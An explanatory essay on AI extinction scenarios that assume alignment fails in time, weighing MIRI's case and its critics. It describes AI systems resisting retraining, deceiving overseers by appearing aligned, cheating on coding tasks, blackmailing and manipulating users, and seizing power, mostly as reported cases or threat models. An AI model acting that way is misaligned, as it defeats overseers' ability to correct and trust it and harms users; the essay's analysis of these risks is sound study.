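# AI scenarios that assume alignment will not be solved in time

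## What these narratives are and where they come from

Some writers and campaign groups describe the future of artificial intelligence (AI) as a choice between two outcomes. In one, a company or government builds a superintelligence, meaning an AI system that substantially surpasses humans in all strategically relevant activities, and everyone dies. In the other, governments agree to stop anyone from building such a system, and humanity survives. These writers and groups deliberately leave out a third outcome, in which someone builds a superintelligence that does what its makers wanted. The leading AI companies say they are working towards this third outcome.

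The good outcome missing from these narratives would require alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers, or humanity, intend. A system whose goals or behaviour do not match is called misaligned. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting a very large set of numbers in a neural network until its outputs score well, rather than writing its goals line by line. This does not guarantee alignment, and engineers cannot yet tell from those numbers what goals the finished system will have.

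These writers set a very low standard for solving alignment. Most of this literature goes back to *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky would count it a success if a powerful AI did some enormous and useful piece of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not require perfect obedience or exact agreement with human values. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," he wrote. The failure he predicts is therefore loss of control, in which AI systems disempower humanity in pursuit of goals people do not share, rather than a superintelligence with slightly skewed priorities. A disempowered humanity could conceivably live on, but Yudkowsky and MIRI expect extinction, chiefly because a system with unrelated goals would find other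 uses for the resources people live on.

Definitions of superintelligence vary slightly between the groups. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. *Superintelligent AI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, defines it as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. The difference rarely matters in the scenarios, because a system with those capacities soon gains that power too.

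### Alignment failure as a premise

A forecast attaches a probability to an event, and anyone can later check it against what happened. A scenario follows one course of events from a set of starting assumptions, and its author need not think that course likely. The two are easy to confuse in this literature. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and the book contains a story in which a fictional AI escapes its laboratory and eventually releases a virus. Soares does not expect events to go like that. *Ex–Google engineer hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he thinks a real escaped AI would probably be quicker. He compared his confidence to that of a chess player who faces the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen and can be sure of losing, but much less sure which piece will deliver checkmate. The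 story's plot is therefore a scenario, while its ending is a very confident forecast.

A simple product shows where alignment comes in. For the route to disaster that runs through a misaligned superintelligence,

P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds it) × P(it is misaligned, given that someone builds it) × P(catastrophe, given that it is misaligned).

These narratives are fixed-premise scenarios, which treat one uncertain matter, here the failure of alignment, as settled and vary only other things. The author sets the chance of misalignment at 1, or so near it that no branch depends on it, and usually does the same with the chance that misalignment ends in catastrophe. When both are fixed, the story can vary only whether someone builds the system. An author could instead leave all of these questions open. A story might have one branch in which a company's alignment research works and another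 in which it does not, and the reader would learn something about what made the difference.

Some of the people involved are open about assuming that alignment will not be solved in time. In the discussion under MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, a commenter defending the institute's approach used "we won't crack open alignment in time" as a premise, and added that without it the case for government intervention would look much weaker.

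Yudkowsky and MIRI claim that alignment may be solvable, but that nobody will solve it before superintelligence arrives on the present course (the time-bound claim). This differs from the claim that no method could ever keep a superintelligence reliably aligned or controlled (the in-principle claim), which Yudkowsky explicitly does not hold. *AGI Ruin* says that humanity could build an aligned superintelligence in perhaps six months if it had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work in practice. Yudkowsky's concern is that nobody has this textbook, and that a failed first attempt at a dangerous level of capability would leave no one to make a second. MIRI likewise expects that ways to build a safe system exist in principle.

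Whether alignment will be solved in time depends on how long it takes and when superintelligence arrives, and both are uncertain. In *The Problem*, MIRI says it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades off. An internal poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023 produced a median of nine years until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI of human-level breadth). The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one outlier of 52. MIRI could easily see alignment taking multiple generations of researchers. If both estimates are even roughly right, superintelligence will arrive well before alignment is solved. The premise would be false if, for example, alignment took ten years and superintelligence took fifteen.

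### A halt, and how it differs from pacing

The second of the two futures depends on a worldwide, enforced halt to development towards superintelligence, with no fixed end date. The halt need not be permanent. MIRI wrote in a footnote to its May 2024 communications strategy that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic and would waste a great deal of potential. *The Problem* calls for a halt until superintelligence "can be made alignable". Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability, and should first use the halt to work on enhancing human intelligence so that smarter people can take up the problem.

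Pacing means slowing AI development without stopping it. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the largest AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz* reports that they want the US government to work with other states to develop tools that could slow AI development if necessary. Pacing is attractive to someone who thinks a few more years might be enough to get alignment right, but to someone who thinks the work needs generations, it mostly postpones the disaster. The choice between slowing AI development and stopping it therefore depends heavily on how long someone expects alignment to take.

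### From alignment research to a campaign

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He came to think that assumption was completely wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on alignment. It changed its research approach several times over the following years. At the end of 2020, Soares wrote that the latest push, which had started in 2017, had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

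*AGI Ruin*, posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2022, also dates from this period. It is a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone, and it contains nearly all of the later premise but not the later remedy. In point 4, Yudkowsky argues that humanity cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because the chips that train AI systems are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. Two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, he argues, five others will have it too. If all the big developers held back together, that would only delay the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. Yudkowsky did not treat such a stop as an available option in 2022. He instead proposed a "pivotal act", in which somebody aligns one very powerful system well enough to use it to prevent everyone else from building a misaligned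 one, though he did not think anyone was on course to achieve this.

Less than a year later, in March 2023, TIME published his article "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs (the long computations that produce an AI system), under an enforceable international agreement. According to MIRI, the article was TIME's most visited page for a week.

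MIRI changed its strategy during 2023, only partly for technical reasons, and announced the change in early 2024. It had long put more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, despite little technical progress, because the difficulties of getting and enforcing an agreement seemed so obvious. Then its hope of a technical solution in time fell further, while the public and policymakers took the idea of extinction from AI more seriously than it had expected. Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened one forum by asking participants for their probability of a doomsday scenario. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported more pessimism about solving alignment in time and, relatively speaking, more hope for agreements between governments. MIRI still thought such policy efforts very unlikely to succeed, and every other plan it knew of even less likely.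 Lisa Thiergart, a member of staff, dissented in a footnote, saying she thought research remained MIRI's greater strength over the medium to long term.

From then on, MIRI aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems at any given time. As a lesser request, it asked governments and laboratories to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop the work later if they decided to. Its May 2024 communications plan listed a short book for general readers, which became *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that AI is dangerous, tells a story of how a disaster might unfold, and then discusses what to do about it.

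Two other organisations now do much of the campaigning. ControlAI briefs lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany and wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. PauseAI is a grassroots movement for a treaty pausing frontier AI development. After the book appeared, PauseAI held public readings in four countries, according to its announcement, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

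In 2026 proposals to ban superintelligent AI reached legislatures. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills in both the US and the UK. Two weeks later Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, published an opinion piece, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urging governments to act now and not wait for "another warning shot". Street protests have stayed small by comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares's campaign for a *March to Stop Superintelligence* in Washington will set a date only once 100,000 people have pledged to come, and by May 2026 it had 1,056 pledges. A London march by PauseAI's British branch in November 2026 drew hundreds, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

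### Who believes it, and how strongly

The published probabilities mostly measure different things, even though they look comparable. The conditions attached to them matter as much as the numbers.

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at over 90% without an aggressive near-term policy response. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) set the same condition but gave no number, calling an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments mount an international effort to suspend frontier research. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a stronger claim with a different condition. They believe that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding. This claim does not cover how likely anyone is to build one.

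In October 2026, an interviewer asked Soares whether there was more than a 50% chance that humans would not be around in ten years. He said there was, though he does not think the outcome is inevitable. Unlike the other figures, this estimate has a deadline and no policy condition, so it already includes the possibility that governments stop the work or that the technology takes longer. It is still consistent with them. If a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, a better-than-even chance of extinction within a decade implies roughly a better-than-even chance that someone builds one in that time.

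Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and has made grants in AI safety, reviewed the book shortly before its release and put his own probability of doom below 25%. He wrote that most people in AI safety see a "5 or 15 or 30 percent" chance that AI turns against humanity in a catastrophic way, and look for the least bad incremental measures. He guessed that MIRI's real figure was 95 to 99%. Alexander named no condition, so his number presumably takes in whatever safety work and regulation he expects, but that can hardly explain the gap. If he agreed with MIRI that a superintelligence would be at least 90% likely to kill everyone, he would have to put the chance of anyone building one below about 28% to reach an overall risk under 25%. But he wrote that AI is coming whether we like it or not, so he and MIRI disagree about alignment itself.

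Other well-known estimates are harder to place. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, has suggested a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years as a reasonable number to give governments. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. In November 2026, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* attributed a figure of 10 to 20% to him. None of these figures came with a stated assumption about policy. Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, said in August 2023 that the probability of an extinction-level catastrophe was probably somewhere between 10% and 90%, a range so wide that it mainly shows how uncertain he was.

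Hardly anyone outside MIRI's circle states a probability high enough to justify treating alignment failure as settled. A halt has wider support. ControlAI says that superintelligence "could cause" human extinction and that no method currently exists to control it. One reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March* said there was a decent chance of joining the march because its sentiment and recommendation seemed directionally right, but objected to the organisers' statement that everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die.

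## The claim that alignment will not be solved in time

### Three claims of different strength

People who say that alignment will fail can mean different things. The strongest claim is that no method could ever work. A weaker claim is that present training techniques will not lead to a working method, so success would require a different way of building AI. The claim that alignment will not be solved in time is only about dates, so a refinement of present techniques could still work eventually.

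Even if present techniques cannot solve alignment, it could still be solved in time if researchers switch to better ones soon enough. And present techniques might work but need thirty more years of study, which could be too late.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is the best-known defender of the in-principle claim. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020) he imagines an AI that must carry out every explicit order, and gives it the order "Disobey!". Whatever the AI does, it fails to carry out an order, so no AI can obey every possible order. A designer can escape the paradox by letting the AI interpret orders sensibly, or act on its own view of the person's real interests. But the more the AI does this, the more it decides for itself, and if it decides everything, people may be safe but are no longer in control. Yampolskiy also argues that nobody can predict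 exactly what a smarter agent will do, since anyone who could would be as smart as the agent. He also draws on results in computer science such as Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some property of interest.

Yampolskiy's most practical argument is that a superintelligence would have to stay safe through every update and every use, indefinitely. If the chance of disaster each year stays at p, the chance of avoiding disaster for n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, however small p is. He compares hoping for permanent safety to hoping for a perpetual motion machine.

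These arguments show that alignment cannot be guaranteed, but Yudkowsky asks for much less than a guarantee. An AI that refused the order "Disobey!" but obeyed all sensible orders would harm nobody. Rice's theorem applies to arbitrary programs, and engineers can limit themselves to programs they know how to check, although today's neural networks are not among them. People can also predict a system's results without predicting its actions, just as they can expect Magnus Carlsen to win a chess game without knowing his moves. The argument from duration is harder to dismiss, but it assumes that the yearly risk stays above some fixed level, and an aligned superintelligence could presumably work on lowering that risk.

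Yudkowsky rejects the in-principle claim and does not rely on any of this. In *AGI Ruin* he illustrates his position with an example from the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used a fiddly function called a sigmoid in each unit, which worked badly in networks with many layers. Its eventual replacement, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Although the ReLU is very simple, the field took decades to find and adopt it. He expects humanity to make its first critical attempt at alignment with similarly fiddly, unreliable methods, because it will not yet have found the simple ones that work.

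In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make claims about both present techniques and time. The book's central sentence, which Kraus (2025) quotes in his Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, limits its prediction to a superintelligence that someone builds "using anything remotely like current techniques". Elsewhere they call the challenge "not surmountable with anything like humanity's current level of knowledge and skill", which is a claim about the present state of understanding and so about time.

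The phrase "remotely like" is vague, and neither author says how different a technique must be before the prediction stops applying to it. If researchers invent a substantially new training method in 2030, the book's central sentence may not apply to a system built with it. To get from that sentence to "alignment will not be solved in time", one must also assume that nobody will find such a method soon enough. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, makes a similar distinction in his reply to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. He says the authors consider the title an easy call, but not the separate question of whether humanity will soon build superintelligence with something like modern methods.

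### Engineers grow these systems and do not design them

The argument for both claims starts from how engineers train AI systems. They run a fairly simple algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, as it works through trillions of words. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted", and compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

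According to *AGI Ruin*, training scores a system's outputs, so it gives engineers no general way to put a particular property inside the system or check that it is there. A system that means well and one that has worked out what its makers want to see could produce the same good output. Tools for looking inside the system are of limited help. Yudkowsky argues that if engineers train a system against a detector of bad thoughts, they select partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that the detector misses.

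Few people dispute that AI systems are grown rather than written by hand, but they disagree about what follows from it. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review for Asterisk magazine, points out that Yudkowsky had already reached his conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AI systems by hand. As she recalls it, he argued then that a system's values would change suddenly while it improved itself. If so, it hardly matters how engineers make the earlier, weaker systems. She adds that growing systems might even help, because they learn from text written by people, which is full of human values and ways of thinking.

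Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that he remembers the old argument differently from Collier. He recalls the worry being that nobody knew how to write down the right values, or how to design a process that would arrive at them. On that reading, the old argument is consistent with the current one, because programmers could not have specified good values by hand and opaque training does not let engineers specify them either. It also follows that the opacity of today's systems is one difficulty among several, and that removing it would not satisfy MIRI.

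Whether researchers can remove it is also open. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, answered Yudkowsky's list soon after it appeared. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) calls Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network) and mostly ignorant of the state of that field. He agrees that the problem looks hard, but argues that Yudkowsky objects to particular ways of using interpretability tools, while future researchers can choose their approach and need to find only one that works.

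### Training leaves the goals open

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an opaque system will not have exactly the goals its makers intended, mainly by analogy with evolution. Natural selection selected our ancestors on a single measure, roughly how many copies of their genes they left behind. In the book, two aliens try to guess what creatures this process will produce. One expects creatures that care about leaving copies of their genes. The other correctly expects creatures with drives that merely went along with reproduction in the ancestral environment, such as a taste for sweet food and a liking for sex. People later invented contraception and sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories. Even people who understand what evolution selected for mostly feel no urge to pursue it.

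*AGI Ruin* stresses that human behaviour diverged from reproductive success very late, long after the invention of farming, during a burst of new technology that upset many old regularities at about the same time. An AI could likewise behave as intended throughout its training and stop doing so once it becomes much more capable, and several safeguards could fail together.

A laboratory experiment showed the same thing on a small scale. *IABIED Book Review*, a survey of the arguments on both sides, describes a 2022 experiment with a video game called CoinRun. Researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin, which they always placed at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end of the level and rarely got the coin. Going to the coin and going to the end had earned identical scores in training, so training did not favour the goal the researchers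 intended. Placing the coin randomly from the start helps, but someone has to notice the ambiguity first. A capable system that already had the wrong goal would also have a reason to resist retraining, since retraining would make that goal less likely to be achieved.

Critics have mainly attacked the evolution analogy, with some success. Kraus observes that no engineer could pause evolution, test the results and change course. Other critics, whose essays *IABIED Book Review* collects, note that natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas AI training directly adjusts every number in the network. They think AI training is more like a person acquiring values while growing up.

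Christiano prefers the analogy of animal breeding, in which breeders choose traits deliberately. He thinks that breeding humans to be friendly and accept correction would quite likely produce people who are friendly across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these people carefully continued the programme, he thinks it would plausibly break down only very far beyond current human abilities.

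Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this. His answer in 2022 was that evolution is the only observed case in which an outer process of selection produced a general intelligence, and that it went wrong. That is true, but it is one case, and the critics' point is that the process differed in ways that bear directly on the result. A better reply looks at what deliberate shaping would select for. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 70% chance that training on human feedback, in the amounts companies will use anyway, is enough to avoid catastrophic misalignment. Harms answers that such training teaches a system to produce what its raters approve of. If slaveholders had done the rating, the AI would have learned to argue for slavery. Where raters approve of something false or harmful, the training pushes towards telling them what they want to hear, and more of the same training does not fix that. (The two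 also disagree about whether today's chatbots count as aligned, which is a question about evidence from recent systems.)

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to. Christiano grants that a very wide range of motivations would lead a sufficiently capable system to behave well in training, and in his own breeding analogy the method eventually fails. They differ over how far good behaviour extends before it fails, which nobody has measured for systems more capable than people. The evidence makes it reasonable to expect that training may leave a system with unintended goals, but does not establish that it always will.

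### Most goals leave no place for people

People who expect unintended goals to be harmful give two reasons. First, almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself, acquire resources and remove threats, and humans both use resources and might switch the system off. Second, very few goals would require people to be alive and flourishing. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence's attitude to human welfare with our attitude to keeping a prime number of stones in the house, which we don't object to but wouldn't think to arrange.

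This also explains why they can be confident about a system whose goals they say nobody can predict. Someone who can't predict the winning lottery number can still be nearly certain that a given ticket will lose. In the book they imagine a chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to delight its users. Once Mink is powerful, what best satisfies its actual drives might be strings of text that mean nothing to a human reader. It need not involve delighted users, just as the sweetest substance a chemist can make need not be food.

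The lottery comparison assumes that every ticket has the same chance, but training does not draw goals at random. One of the essays in *IABIED Book Review* makes this point with an example from statistics. Infinitely many curves pass exactly through any set of data points, and almost all of them are useless for predicting the next point. Large neural networks generalise well in practice, even though the same counting would predict that they memorise their training data and fail on everything new. They generalise because the training algorithm heavily favours some solutions over others. Counting the possible goals is therefore of little use without knowing which goals the training favours. Some critics go further and suggest that human values may be a pattern that any good learner of human text would pick up.

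But what a network knows and what it aims at may not generalise in the same way. *AGI Ruin* argues that training corrects a system's false beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions, but does not correct a goal that matches the intended one on every training example and departs from it elsewhere. Yudkowsky concludes from this that capabilities will generalise further than alignment. Christiano accepts much of this argument, and thinks an AI learns an accurate model of the world more robustly than it learns to be nice. An AI's understanding of human values is therefore weak evidence that it shares them.

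Yudkowsky has also moved away from the simplest form of the counting argument. Harms reports in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Yudkowsky now worries less about an AI that shares nearly all human values but lacks an important one, because current methods are too crude to get that close. He expects a system to get a few things roughly right within its training conditions but to be most satisfied by a situation quite different from them. The objection about curves does not refute this version. But this version assumes that the system pushes its goals to an extreme, and a system content with moderate amounts of what it likes might leave people plenty of room.

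Collier notes that the book answers several suggested reasons an AI might spare humanity, such as that people could be useful to it, trade with it, or serve as pets. She finds some of the answers good and others less so. She says most people in AI safety agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but are more divided on whether this would mean extinction.

### Only one attempt at the dangerous level

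Engineers usually solve hard problems by making mistakes and correcting them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this stops working for an AI that could kill everyone. They compare such an AI to a space probe, which no repair crew can reach and which meets conditions that ground tests cannot fully reproduce. They also compare it to a nuclear reactor, where events can happen too fast for operators to respond and a small change in the reaction rate separates a working reactor from an explosion. Their third comparison is to computer security, where an intelligent adversary looks for any case the designers missed, and with a superintelligence that adversary could be the system itself.

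While AI systems are too weak to be dangerous, researchers can fail safely and learn from it, but Yudkowsky doubts that they can learn enough. In *AGI Ruin*, he asks when an AI would first try to deceive its makers by appearing more aligned than it is. If that problem appears about midway through all the problems of superintelligence, around half of them will first appear after systems have begun to deceive, when good behaviour is only weak evidence of alignment.

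Christiano agrees that humanity has to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks it can learn something about alignment beforehand. He says Yudkowsky often moves from the claim that the first critical try has to succeed to the claim that nothing can be learned before it. Researchers can build small models of the failures they fear, including deception, and test remedies. If they solve deception, they can study later problems in systems that are not deceiving them, and if they fail, those problems will not matter because everyone will be dead. Christiano also sees no reason to expect a single large jump from safe systems to dangerous ones, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases.

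Collier built her review around this point. She argues that the claim that humanity gets only one shot depends on a break between present AI and superintelligence so sharp that studying present AI teaches nothing about superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares's book barely argues for such a break. If progress is continuous, she writes, there will be more than one shot. Kraus also writes that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear why they expect a clean division between AIs weak enough to study safely and AIs powerful enough to wipe out humanity.

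Harms answers in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the number of attempts has nothing to do with the speed of progress. If astronomers discovered an asteroid on course for Earth, with time for only one mission to deflect it, everything humanity already knows about spacecraft would be relevant, but humanity would still get one attempt, because a failure would be global and irreversible. Studying weaker AIs is like practising on easier targets. Harms thinks this research is useful and does some of it himself, but he does not expect it to be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares apparently agree. A reader discussing *More Was Possible* on LessWrong quoted their book's online supplement, which says that thresholds "don't matter all that much" to the argument.

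Harms is right about the asteroid, but his answer changes what the premise can show. A failure would be worse for being irreversible, but its likelihood depends on how much the practice helps, and gradual progress would give more practice, on systems more like the real thing. Collier replied in the comments that she had put the point about an intelligence explosion too strongly. She takes the real disagreement to be with Yudkowsky and Soares's attempt to show that nothing anyone plans to do can work at all. In her view, gradual progress gives a strong reason to think humanity might be fine, though it doesn't show that humanity definitely will be. She would have agreed with a book that argued for an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying.

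The premise also assumes that the misaligned system wins. Kraus lists this as one of his three unsettled questions because intelligence is not the same as power. Companies could tighten their security and use cheap, fast AI models to monitor the powerful ones. A superhuman AI might still need slow laboratory experiments to develop a weapon, and it might face billions of other capable AIs, some of which might be on our side. Harms replies to Collier that "it" in the book's title means a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, so a weaker AI that tries and fails does not count. This reading makes part of the title true by definition. It leaves open how soon after the first superhuman systems anyone would build such a superintelligence, and what people could learn in between.

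### Understanding falls behind capability

The claim that alignment will not be solved in time also requires that researchers cannot prepare for as long as they need. If they could, they might still solve a hard problem that allows only one real attempt. Christiano disputes much of Yudkowsky's list but largely agrees with him about the time pressure. He expects only a short time between weak AI systems and very strong ones. He also thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it until it is too late.

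Christiano disagrees about who will be doing the research. He expects AI systems to become useful for studying alignment, by generating ideas and spotting flaws in them, well before they become catastrophically dangerous. He argues that by the time they can double the pace of AI research, they can also greatly speed up alignment research. If both speed up together, a forecast based on human researchers' slow progress so far could be badly wrong. Kraus calls this perhaps the most important reason for optimism.

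Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to discover such techniques on its own would already be too intelligent and too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell its good proposals from its bad ones. Christiano finds the second claim implausible, because in nearly every field of research it is much easier to check an answer than to find one. *AGI Ruin* gives a reason why alignment might be an exception. The system making the proposal could be trying to fool the people checking it, and the world is too complicated for them to trace the proposal's consequences. The best counter is Kraus's limited claim that it seems hard to rule out that some AI will be capable enough to have useful ideas while being aligned enough to consistently avoid murdering people. Yudkowsky and Soares need to rule this out, since they hold that no such help will arrive in time.

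Kraus's remaining question is what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Job losses, terrorism or AI-driven scams could alarm the public and lead governments to slow AI development, which would give researchers more time to solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their online supplement that humanity is not great at responding to shocks. Kraus thinks such a sweeping claim would need a book of its own.

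### Where the certainty comes from

Bentham's Bulldog tried to put numbers on the whole chain. He gives a 90% chance that someone eventually builds AI able to seize power, 30% that ordinary training fails to align it, 30% that better methods fail as well, 40% that no near-disaster leads people to shut it down in time, and 80% that it is then able to defeat humanity. Multiplied together,

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026,

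or 2.6%, a figure that he himself regards as appallingly high. Suppose one grants MIRI that alignment fails for certain and leaves his other numbers alone. The product rises to 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, about 29%. For him, then, the failure of alignment makes a roughly elevenfold difference and still does not make catastrophe likely.

Harms objects that anyone can make almost any event look improbable by splitting it into enough stages and assigning each a modest probability. His parody gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, which implies a 63% chance of doom. The stages also depend on each other. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog thought, and his confidence in the better methods should fall. Raising their chance of failure from 30% to 80%, for instance, raises his total estimate from 2.6% to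 about 7%. Harms also names dangers that the list omits, such as people gradually losing control to AI systems without a coup. These criticisms of the low estimate are fair, but they don't justify a high estimate.

Several of the premises support a substantial risk but are consistent with moderate estimates of it. These are that AI systems are opaque, that training does not guarantee the intended goals, and that a failure above some level of capability would be final. Christiano accepts all or nearly all of them and concludes that powerful AI has a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity.

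Near-certainty of catastrophe requires stronger versions of the other premises. Nearly every goal that training might produce must be fatal, which the counting argument does not show. What researchers learn from weaker systems must always be insufficient, and any help they get from AI must be insufficient or too late. The system must also be able to defeat everyone who resists it. If there is a 30% chance that any one of these premises is wrong and that its failure would save people, then the confidence of over 90% that MIRI's leaders express is unjustified.

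Harms does not claim that the book justifies that confidence, and he thinks non-experts who finish it as pessimistic as its authors are making a mistake. He says their pessimism comes from many years of looking for solutions and not finding any. Outsiders can't easily judge how much that experience should count as evidence, and Christiano gives it little weight. He points out that society as a whole has spent very little effort on alignment, and that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He concludes that we mostly don't know how hard the problem is, that it may well be very hard, and that people may well fail to solve it even if it turns out to be easy.

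## Whether the claim can be tested

### The charge that nothing could count against it

Yudkowsky and Soares base their pessimism on years of failed attempts that outsiders cannot inspect. Outsiders can check the theory's predictions against existing AI systems, but *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that it predicts nothing definite about them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the debate because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

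They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask to see an unfriendly superintelligence. Instead, they want a theory of training that makes checkable predictions about weaker systems, and evidence that those predictions came true. In the chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that explains why training goes wrong, they count roughly 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about the invented chatbot Mink, and they find effectively no empirical research.

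The book's online appendix comes closer to evidence by listing six kinds of misbehaviour by real systems, including blackmail by one of Anthropic's Claude models, regular cheating on coding tasks by another, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are distinctly human, and rare in chatbots, so the cases fit better with the idea that AIs pick up human drives.

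Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to the fact that chatbots are usually friendly, because companies trained them repeatedly until they sounded that way. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning would cast suspicion on any coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Someone could share food for many reasons, including to poison everybody, but nobody takes that possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot. The comparison is only partly fair, because people know from long experience that coworkers rarely poison anyone, and no company has trained the coworker on thousands of examples to look generous.

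Barnett and colleagues also object to Yudkowsky and Soares's record. They say the two foresaw neither language models nor how easily companies would get such capable systems to act friendly. They also say that whenever new evidence seemed to go against the two, they replied that their theory had allowed for it all along.

These complaints are somewhat inconsistent. If the cases in the appendix really support the opposite conclusion, then observations can count against the theory, which makes it falsifiable. It is also falsifiable if, as claimed in the essay, it would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely if ever catch them doing. It is still fair to make the narrower criticism that Yudkowsky and Soares did not state beforehand which observations would make them less confident.

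### Published replies

In a reply to the essay, a commenter who signs as S.K. points out that no known AI could survive without people or take over the world, so a model would gain nothing by trying to destroy humanity. On this view, aligned and misaligned models would both leave humanity alone for now, so the lack of plots is weak evidence of alignment.

S.K. also doubts that the misbehaviour is so human. OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post about it on Reddit, and S.K. sees the same obsession in some Claude models. Grok became "MechaHitler" after its makers told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, but almost no ordinary person would respond to that instruction by imitating Hitler. S.K. adds that if the drives do turn out to be human, alignment could be at least as hard as keeping Germans from embracing Nazism would have been.

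When a reader reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter defended the use of logical rather than empirical arguments. The commenter said that the dangerous behaviours may not appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers produce them in a laboratory, people dismiss the result as a toy. Another called the dispute over "alien" preferences a red herring, because a single human who became superintelligent would also be very dangerous. Both are reasonable answers to a demand for direct evidence. But a logical argument needs true premises, and several premises here are factual claims about what training does to a neural network.

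Soares's comparison with a chess game against Magnus Carlsen shows that a theory may be right about the outcome even if it cannot predict the path. But confidence about the outcome still needs a basis. In chess, that basis is Carlsen's long public record of beating people, and no such record exists for superintelligence.

Soares gives his forecast a date, putting the odds of extinction within ten years at better than even. Gioino reports that Soares has not added to his retirement account in a decade, which suggests that he means it. The forecast is still a poor test, because nobody would be left to confirm an extinction, and survival would not show that he was wrong about alignment. He also gives survival a substantial chance, and a halt to AI development could explain it.

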